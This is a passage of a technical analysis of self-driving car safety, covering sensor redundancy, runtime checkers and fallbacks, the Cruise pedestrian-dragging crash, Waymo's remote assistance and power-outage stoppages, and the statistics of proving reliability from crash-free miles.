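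Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, designs around separate channels. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives with cameras alone and one with radar and lidar alone. The production vehicle combines both subsystems. This is stronger redundancy than a camera and a lidar that each supply what the other lacks, because each subsystem has to handle the whole scene.

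*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) calculates that if two redundant subsystems each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million hours. It concludes that the vehicle would be 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but its own figure for humans, one injury accident per 50,000 hours, gives a ratio of 2,000. If the failures had a correlation of 0.1, the time between joint failures would fall to about 100,000 hours.

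*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defends the assumption that errors in different sensors are approximately independent. It concedes that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that they cause different mistakes. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may detect one that isn't there because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. This is only partly convincing, because fog and rain also weaken the pulses and can make lidar miss real objects. Radar copes better with weather, so it may matter more to the argument than lidar.

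Reliability also depends on the rule for combining the subsystems. If the vehicle brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both miss, but it also brakes for every false detection from either one. If each produces one false detection per 100 hours, the vehicle brakes needlessly about once every 50 hours.

Mobileye counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash. These are much rarer than missed frames because, as *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) explains, a perception error can cause a collision only in a critical driving situation. The correlations implied by Cao and colleagues' data are therefore for a different kind of failure. Crash-causing errors could be less correlated across sensors, because a crash usually requires a longer miss, which gives one sensor more time to detect what another misses, or more correlated, because the longest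 misses may come from objects that are hard for every sensor to detect.

Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* claims that two independent subsystems can reduce the driving data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. The lower figure is about right for testing each subsystem separately, because about 30,000 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a subsystem fails less than once in 10,000 hours.

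Using separate camera and radar-lidar subsystems does not show that they fail independently. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 camera failures coincides with a radar-lidar failure, Mobileye would need to observe about 30,000 camera failures with no coinciding radar-lidar failure. At one camera failure per 10,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours. Gottschalk and colleagues, using a different calculation, also conclude that proving such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

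A weaker claim takes much less data to support. About 30 camera failures with no radar and lidar failure at the same time would show that fewer than one in ten is shared, and would take about 300,000 hours to collect. The evidence would have to come from vehicles that carry both sets of sensors, because a car with only cameras cannot show whether radar and lidar would have failed at the same moment. Mobileye can draw on billions of miles from customers' driver-assistance systems, but miles driven with only cameras cannot provide this evidence.

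## Runtime monitoring and safe fallback

It would take hundreds of millions of hours of driving to show that two complex perception channels almost never fail together. Engineers therefore often pair the learned software with a much simpler program that checks each path the network proposes while the vehicle drives. If a path fails the check, the vehicle carries out a basic manoeuvre such as stopping. The simpler program only has to recognise dangerous paths, so engineers can write it as ordinary code and review it line by line.

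### How a checker overrules the planner

Engineers call this arrangement doer/checker/fallback. In the version that Salako and Muhammad describe, the learned channel (the doer) proposes a path and speed, and the checker examines the proposal and the intermediate results behind it. A selector then passes the proposal to the vehicle's controls, rejects it, or switches to a fallback channel.

Suppose the doer proposes a path ten times a second. The checker might first confirm that the latest path is fresh, since a frozen computer could keep sending an old one. It can then test whether the tyres have enough grip to follow the path. Taking a bend of 20-metre radius at 15 metres per second needs a sideways acceleration of about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. Finally, the checker confirms that the path stays on the road and clear of every obstacle.

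The checker must also reject a bad proposal while the fallback can still succeed. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second needs 44 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the checker rejects the proposal only when a stationary lorry is 35 metres ahead, braking cannot stop the vehicle in time.

If the checker gets its list of obstacles from the doer's detector, it will approve a path through a pedestrian whom the detector missed, which is a common-cause failure. To catch such misses, the checker needs its own way of finding obstacles.

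### Perception Simplex and its guarantee

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a checker of this kind around Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Apollo drives, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles in the lidar data using a geometric algorithm with no neural network. The algorithm works upwards through each vertical column of lidar points. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is nearly level, and on the back of a car it is nearly vertical. A change in slope of more than 10° marks an obstacle. The algorithm does not classify what it finds, because a vehicle can avoid an object without identifying it.

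For each obstacle it finds, the safety layer checks whether Apollo has reported something in the same place. If Apollo has not, and the vehicle could hit the obstacle before stopping, the safety layer brakes.

The algorithm is simple enough for Bansal and colleagues to derive how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. From this they calculate a maximum safe speed,

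v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the vehicle's braking deceleration, L the longest computing delay, and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 seconds, and the maximum speed came to 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). This implies a stopping distance of only about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the algorithm could be certain of detecting the back of a car only when it was much closer.

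Below that speed, the vehicle is guaranteed to stop before it hits any stationary obstacle that Apollo has missed, provided the obstacle is at least the specified height. The guarantee does not cover oncoming cars or pedestrians who walk into the vehicle's path. It also assumes that every laser pulse that hits a solid object produces a usable reflection, which fog, dust, rain and very reflective or transparent surfaces can prevent. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth, which would lower the maximum speed to about 12 metres per second. Dense fog reduces the range to a hundredth, or one metre.

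The assumed delay of 0.01 seconds is also optimistic. When Bansal and colleagues timed the safety layer, its two parts took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds, or about 0.05 seconds in total. This increase alone has little effect on the maximum speed, but a total delay of 0.35 seconds, allowing for the lidar sweep and the brakes, would reduce it to about 15.4 metres per second. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, not the later steps that group points and remove noise.

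The safety layer intervenes only when Apollo has missed an obstacle altogether. If Apollo detects a deer and still drives towards it, the safety layer releases the brakes, because hitting the deer may be safer than the alternatives and the layer has no way to determine whether it is. Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe collision as one reason for their work, but their checker would probably not have prevented it, because Uber's software tracked the woman until the crash but predicted her path incorrectly.

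Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public Waymo dataset. They excluded objects that were too close for the roof lidar to detect or that posed no risk of collision, leaving 7,565 objects. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 (97.8%) as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle in two, so they concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own system, and many of the 7,565 were the same few objects in successive frames.

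A further set of 2,400 simulations placed a stationary vehicle in the road. In some of them, this obstacle was left out of the copy of Apollo's detections that the safety layer received. At speeds below the limit, the outcomes of these runs matched those of runs in which the car braked from the start, but above the limit the car crashed more often when the obstacle was hidden.

### Signs that a network may be wrong

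Other monitors check for indirect evidence that a network's output is unreliable. One kind checks for unfamiliar inputs by taking the numbers that one of the network's last layers produces for an image and measuring how far they are from the values typical of the training images. It uses these numbers rather than pixels because every camera image is new. If one of the layer's numbers averaged 10 in training with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is four standard deviations away. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, extends this to many numbers at once and accounts for how they vary together.

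Such a monitor can miss an overturned trailer if the network represents it much like an ordinary lorry, and it can react to a harmless new advertisement. It may also fail to react when the network misses a pedestrian on a familiar street.

Another kind of monitor runs several networks trained from different random initial weights and estimates uncertainty from how much their outputs disagree. If five networks score the same object 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for "pedestrian", the disagreement is a good reason to slow the vehicle. But networks trained on the same images may all give high scores to the same wrong answer, and running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one.

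Comparing sensors is more promising. On nuScenes, Cao and colleagues' lidar detector found about 42% of the objects that their camera detector missed, and the camera detector found about 22% of those that the lidar detector missed. A monitor that compared these two detectors would therefore overlook more than half of the camera detector's misses and more than three-quarters of the lidar detector's. It would also report a disagreement for 31% of all labelled objects, which is far too many to brake for, so it would have to ignore distant and irrelevant objects.

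Plausibility checks use basic physics to detect impossible perception results. A car that appears to move 15 metres between frames 0.1 seconds apart would be travelling at 540 km/h, so at least one of the positions must be wrong. A pedestrian in the middle of an empty road cannot vanish between frames. These checks need little computation and are easy to review, but they miss errors that are physically possible, such as consistently placing a cyclist two metres too far to the left.

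### Missed alarms and needless braking

Unfamiliar scenes are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks the scene once a second, detects 95% of unfamiliar scenes, and raises a false alarm in 1% of familiar ones. If one second in 10,000 is unfamiliar, 100 hours of driving contain 36 unfamiliar seconds. The monitor catches about 34 of them and raises about 3,600 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. With a stricter threshold, it might raise only 36 false alarms but catch only 22 of the 36 unfamiliar seconds.

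Needless braking can injure people. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 72 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² for a plastic bag. A driver following one second behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard, and hits the robotaxi at a relative speed of about 38 km/h.

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring the problem to persist before the vehicle responds. At ten frames a second, waiting for three frames in a row instead of one adds 0.2 seconds, during which this robotaxi travels four metres. The delay matters little if the obstacle is 80 metres away but may be disastrous at 20 metres. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe shows how dangerous waiting can be. It therefore makes sense for a vehicle to ease off the accelerator at the first doubtful frame, when a mistake does little harm, and brake hard only if the obstacle is close or the evidence becomes strong.

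### A formula for following distance

A checker also needs a definition of a dangerous plan. Mobileye proposed one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, as a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules cover sideways gaps, right of way and hidden road users, but the best known gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max).

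Here v_r is the speed of the rear vehicle and v_f is the speed of the front vehicle. The rear vehicle's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear vehicle must be able to brake at b_min or harder, and b_max is the hardest the front vehicle might brake. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear vehicle covers before it stops, and the last is the front vehicle's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

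Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

If the rear car keeps at least this distance, and brakes as the rule requires when the gap becomes too small, it will not hit the front car. This is a mathematical result that holds however the front car brakes, up to 8 m/s².

The calculated distance is safe only if the numbers in the formula are accurate. On a wet road where the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 40.4 metres. If it keeps only 29.35 metres and the front car brakes fully, it hits the front car at about 34 km/h. Perception errors have similar effects. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the software estimates 20, the required distance is 40.3 metres, but the checker will accept 29.35. If the detector misses the front car, the checker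 does not calculate a required distance for it.

The front car can also stop faster than any brakes allow, for instance by hitting a stationary lorry. To be safe in that case, the rear car would have to stay about 54 metres behind, and in dense traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Developers therefore have to choose which braking limits are reasonable, as these cannot be derived mathematically.

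### The Cruise collision

When a checker rejects a plan, a Level 4 vehicle can fall back on a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. Depending on what still works, it may brake in its lane, pull over, or drive slowly to a safer place. The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading because the risk that remains once the vehicle has stopped need not be minimal, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Reaching that condition can also be dangerous.

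On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Koopman combined details from their reports into a single timeline.

The woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of a junction. While she was in the robotaxi's lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned component predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. She left the lane, but oncoming traffic made her stop in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

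The woman entered the robotaxi's lane about 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided the impact. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) gives this as the reason the robotaxi pulled over. The robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a positioning error kept the software from detecting this. The robotaxi stopped because the software detected a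 spinning wheel, not a person, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Axios also reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman, but this can be true only of the earlier part of the event. In Koopman's timeline, which draws on the same investigation, the software stopped tracking her two seconds before the robotaxi hit her and recognised her only intermittently after that. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. A plausibility check might have helped, since a pedestrian who disappears just in front of a car as it hits something is probably under it.

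Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the collision is an example of functional insufficiency. The vehicle misjudged the collision as a side impact, and the fallback did what Cruise had designed it to do after one. Koopman argues that the vehicle should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the vehicle was already pulling over.

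California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying in part that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in November. According to NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles that might pull over after a collision when they should stay where they were.

Staying put after every collision would have prevented the dragging, but it could leave a damaged car in a fast motorway lane. Waymo's February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey describes a system that pulls over after detecting a collision, whether or not a human has confirmed the collision. This is a sensible response to most collisions, but it is safe only if the vehicle can detect when a person may be underneath.

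### What remote assistance can do

Remote staff can help when a vehicle has stopped or cannot determine how to proceed. At Waymo, a vehicle sends a question, such as whether it can pass an obstruction, and an agent answers it or suggests a path. Staff do not watch the vehicles continuously, and the vehicle's software still controls the driving and can reject the advice. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that a specially trained agent could also move a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 mph, but that nobody had yet used this tool outside training. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that its staff can only give advice, and that a lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if its request went unanswered. Tesla allows its staff to drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office.

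Remote assistance is too slow to prevent most collisions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way transmission time of 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The remote agent must also understand the scene and respond, so an answer takes what Waymo calls "a matter of seconds". Waymo says its vehicles must avoid collisions without such help.

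Markey's office criticises the companies for differences in transmission time, which averages about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Such delays matter a great deal for remote driving, but much less for advice that takes seconds anyway. Two other findings in the report seem more important. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help, so outsiders cannot judge whether they have enough staff. Federal investigators also found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A vehicle is least able to reject bad advice reliably when it most needs help, since uncertain perception may be the reason for its request.

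### The San Francisco power cut

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. This can work well as long as vehicles request help at different times. If 700 request it at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last vehicle waits five minutes for its answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some vehicles waited in the road and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the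 outage also knocked out mobile networks and emphasises the danger of vehicles losing contact with remote staff, but Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes each, totaling at least 53 hours, as Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*. Some of the vehicles blocked emergency crews and buses. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold (*Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, KTVU). At a hearing in March, Waymo blamed the hotline delays on a surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

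Waiting for confirmation at a dark junction is a cautious choice for a single car, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can obstruct a fire engine. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, suggests that software which treats each vehicle as independent may struggle to clear such a jam, because certain vehicles have to move before others can.

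Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and told its vehicles to pull over so that it could return them to its depots in stages. It had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer vehicles, and said they had worked during smaller outages. It has since begun giving its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but more vehicles will cross without a human check, and a mistake could cause a collision instead of a traffic jam.

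## How much failure-free driving would prove reliability

Checkers and fallbacks stop some failures from causing harm, but a developer still has to find out how many others do cause it. The obvious method is to drive the complete vehicle on real roads and count the crashes and deaths. A few million miles can reveal something about common crashes. Showing that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles, and showing that it is slightly lower takes billions.

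### The zero-failure bound

If a vehicle fails at a constant rate of λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is exp(−λn). An assessor can choose n so that a vehicle with this failure rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through. Setting exp(−λn) = 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3/λ.

A vehicle that drives this far without a failure has demonstrated, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below λ. Here, 95% confidence means that a vehicle with a failure rate of λ or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular vehicle's failure rate is below λ is not necessarily 95%.

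*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show a lower death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a lower injury rate would take less than 4 million miles without a reported injury.

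The test is hard to pass even for a good vehicle. Human driving leads to about three deaths per 275 million miles on average, so a vehicle as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing. A vehicle twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Comparing two similar rates takes far more driving. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths on average and the fleet about 43. The fleet's count has a standard deviation of about 6.6 (the square root of 43), so a gap of 11 deaths is only just statistically significant at the 95% level. The fleet has only about an even chance of showing a gap that large, because its count is about as likely to be above 43 as below.

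| Claim about the fleet's death rate, at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1.09 per 100 million miles, with no deaths in the test | 275 million |
| The same, with one death in the test | about 435 million |
| Below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | about 5 billion |
| Known to within 20%, if it is about equal to the human rate | 8.8 billion |

### Failure rates too low to test

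Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier, with stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10⁻⁹. A system that just met this target would have a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

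Developers repair software as they test it, but reaching the target this way could still take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but at ten inputs a second, the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

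In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered evidence besides testing, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining all of this evidence supports stronger claims than testing alone, but still not claims of ultrahigh dependability.

The road death rate is a less extreme target. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one per 3.7 million hours. Butler and Finelli would class this as "moderate reliability", and a fleet of a few thousand cars can accumulate the hours in a few years. But the fleet has to carry passengers on public roads to collect the evidence, so someone has to decide that the vehicles are safe enough to operate before the evidence exists. For the strictest class of hardware, ISO 26262 sets a target of one dangerous failure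 per 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate at the same speed would take about 7.5 billion failure-free miles.

### What the count assumes

The formula treats every mile as a test of the same vehicle, but developers keep changing the software. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes each release as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer covers. Strictly, the count of failure-free miles should restart with every release, but that would discard useful evidence, since most releases probably resemble the one before. Jang's model combines a city's own crash record with the average of the other cities. For four cities in which Waymo had driven 116 million miles, each city's own record received a weight of only 12% to 46%. The record of a single software version in a single city would deserve much less weight.

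Test miles must also resemble the miles that the reliability claim covers. Engineers call the conditions of actual use, and how often each occurs, the operational profile. If only 1% of a 275-million-mile test took place on snow, the developer has 2.75 million miles of evidence about driving on snow. That is enough to rule out a death rate above about 1.09 per million miles there, a bound 100 times weaker than the overall one. The overall bound would therefore not apply if the developer moved the service to a snowier city.

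*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and keeps a separate estimate for each. It weights these estimates by how often the situations occur and tracks how little is known about each one. With eight observations in a situation, 20% of the assessor's belief stays uncommitted, compared with 0.2% after 998. A single pooled failure rate would hide this difference. The method still treats the failure rate within each situation as roughly constant, which becomes less realistic as the situations become broader.

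Failures must also be independent of each other. The San Francisco power cut led to nearly 1,600 long stoppages of Waymo vehicles in one day. Most of them had the same cause, and another such day could come in a month or in ten years, so treating the stoppages as independent would greatly overstate the precision of the estimated stoppage rate.

Finally, the record has to be complete. If 30% of the fleet's failures go unrecorded, a record with no failures must cover about 390 million miles instead of 275 million to support the same claim. Deaths are unlikely to go unrecorded, but if a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way, the failure may not appear in any log.

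### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound does not account for what the assessor knew before the test, such as results from a test track. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor first assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates (the prior), then uses the test results to raise some of these probabilities and lower others.

Few assessors can justify a complete prior. They may be able to defend a single statement, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle meets its design target. Conservative Bayesian inference takes all the priors consistent with this statement and uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

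Let ε be the target failure rate, a the prior confidence that the vehicle meets it, and b the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The most sceptical prior places probability a on a rate of exactly ε, and the rest on a rate just above b. After n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than b is at least

a·exp(−εn) / [a·exp(−εn) + (1 − a)·exp(−bn)].

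Suppose b is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the target is a tenth of that. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the vehicle meets the target needs 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than b. One who starts with 50% needs 300 million miles, slightly more than the zero-failure bound, and one who starts with 95% needs no driving. Any saving in miles therefore depends on how well the prior is justified.

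Salako and Muhammad extended the method to a safety monitor, whose failures are either false alarms or misses. Their four theorems give the lowest justified confidence, two for when the kind of failure is known and two for when it is not. In each pair, one theorem applies when the assessor can state a minimum probability only for failures overall, and the other when the assessor can state separate minimums for false alarms and misses.

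In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one mistake in 9 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% confident in a slightly weaker claim. While the monitor makes no mistakes, all four theorems give the same result. They differ if it makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions, which take 25 million hours at ten decisions a second. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor needs about 9 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, she needs about 10 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. This assumes that false alarms and misses each have a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. Without a separate minimum for each, her confidence drops to zero and no further driving can restore it.

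A more detailed log can make the assessor less confident. Suppose it shows that the mistake was a miss. A sceptic can argue that a good monitor would almost never miss anything and that nearly all of its few mistakes would be false alarms, so a miss is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. An assessor who does not know the type of failure cannot make that argument, so the "worst-case" confidence she calculates is not the lowest possible. Salako and Muhammad recommend that she calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures into misses and false alarms, and use the lowest. For two failures, that means zero, one or two misses.

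The thousandfold difference is an upper bound on the error a coarse log could cause in this example, and the typical error may be much smaller. The paper acknowledges that nobody could have chosen the sceptical priors in advance, because they depend on what the monitor later does. Its failure targets are illustrative.

Salako and Muhammad also tested what happens if successive decisions may depend on each other. The worst-case confidence rose at first as correct decisions accumulated, then fell towards zero. Even a bad monitor can produce a very long run of correct decisions if conditions stay easy, so a long run is weaker evidence than it appears.

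### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest public record of driverless operation comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares these vehicles' crashes with those of human drivers, using police records from the same counties and giving more weight to the areas where its vehicles drive most. It counts every crash in which its vehicle made contact, regardless of fault, except when the vehicle was properly parked.

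Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The city figures also add up to three, with two in San Francisco, one in Phoenix and none elsewhere. The other counts below come from the same calculation, and the intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's count.

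| Crashes | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Three crashes are enough for a strong conclusion because Waymo's serious-crash rate is so far below the human benchmark. It would remain significantly lower even if the benchmark were six times too high.

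Waymo does not list deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's vehicles had been in no fatal crashes, the zero-failure bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly too high to show a rate below the national one. If each of the three serious crashes had killed one person, the interval would run from 0.2 to 3.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the vehicles could be much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers.

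The national rate is also a poor benchmark for robotaxis because it includes motorways, rural roads and motorcycles, and because it counts people killed, while Waymo counts its vehicles that were in crashes. The unit matters for other crashes too. Police in the United States recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the lower number would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

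Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need over 40 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. However, a fleet with a very low death rate could show much sooner that it is safer than human drivers.

### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo's totals combine data from all its software releases. If a new release doubled the rate of serious crashes, from about 1.1 to 2.2 per 100 million miles, there would still be an 80% chance of no serious crashes in its first 10 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the data into smaller portions makes the statistics weaker, and it relies on separate tests before each release. The crash record supports the claim that the service has been safer than human driving, but it is much weaker evidence about the safety of a new release.

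The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few motorway miles for a separate comparison. None of its current cities gets much snow. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark could be too high or too low, depending on when Waymo's vehicles drive.

Under-reporting could bias the comparison in either direction. Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for crashes with any injury, assuming that police records miss 32% of them. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there. But it also leaves a crash out of the serious-injury category if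 it cannot obtain the police report in time. If two serious crashes were left out this way, including them would raise the count from three to five and lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

A robotaxi is often empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found nobody inside the vehicle in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes of all American operators from 2021 to 2024, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. The share was 44% for occupied robotaxis alone, so empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap. If passengers in every vehicle raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion, there would be about 285 instead of 183, still 72% below the benchmark. This is a rough estimate from 167 crashes. But empty seats cannot explain why Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, against a benchmark of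 93, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The benchmark describes the average driver, including drunk and distracted drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Kalra and Paddock report that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol impairment, but nobody knows how many miles impaired drivers cover, so a reliable crash rate for unimpaired drivers can't be calculated. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this gap. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than the average car and 90% fewer than recent models, which have better safety equipment.

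Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. According to Jang, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless vehicles were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The smaller reduction is consistent with the earlier result because this measure includes crashes that damage only property. The study is a valuable check on the analysis but a weaker check on the data, because outsiders depend on Waymo for its mileage.

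A fleet with a low average rate can also have a specific, repeated failure, such as passing stopped school buses, which can justify a recall before it has injured anyone or affected any of these rates.

### What kinds of crashes driverless vehicles have

Jang studied whether driverless vehicles have a different mix of crash types from human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can cover every operator that reports to NHTSA. Jang used a language model to sort the operators' written crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang then repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash, because operators must report far smaller collisions than human drivers do.

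Two differences from human drivers appeared under every definition. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 23% to 46% as large a share of crashes as among human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes made up 19% to 56% as large a share. Waymo's own figures show a similar pattern. Its injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of its injury crashes.

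In the more severe rear-end crashes, Jang found that another driver hit the driverless vehicle about eight times as often as the driverless vehicle hit the car ahead. Needless braking by the driverless vehicle could produce this pattern. If that were the main cause, one might expect driverless vehicles to be stationary unusually often when a rear-end crash happens, but they were stationary in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This evidence is only indirect, because a vehicle that brakes sharply may still be moving when another hits it.

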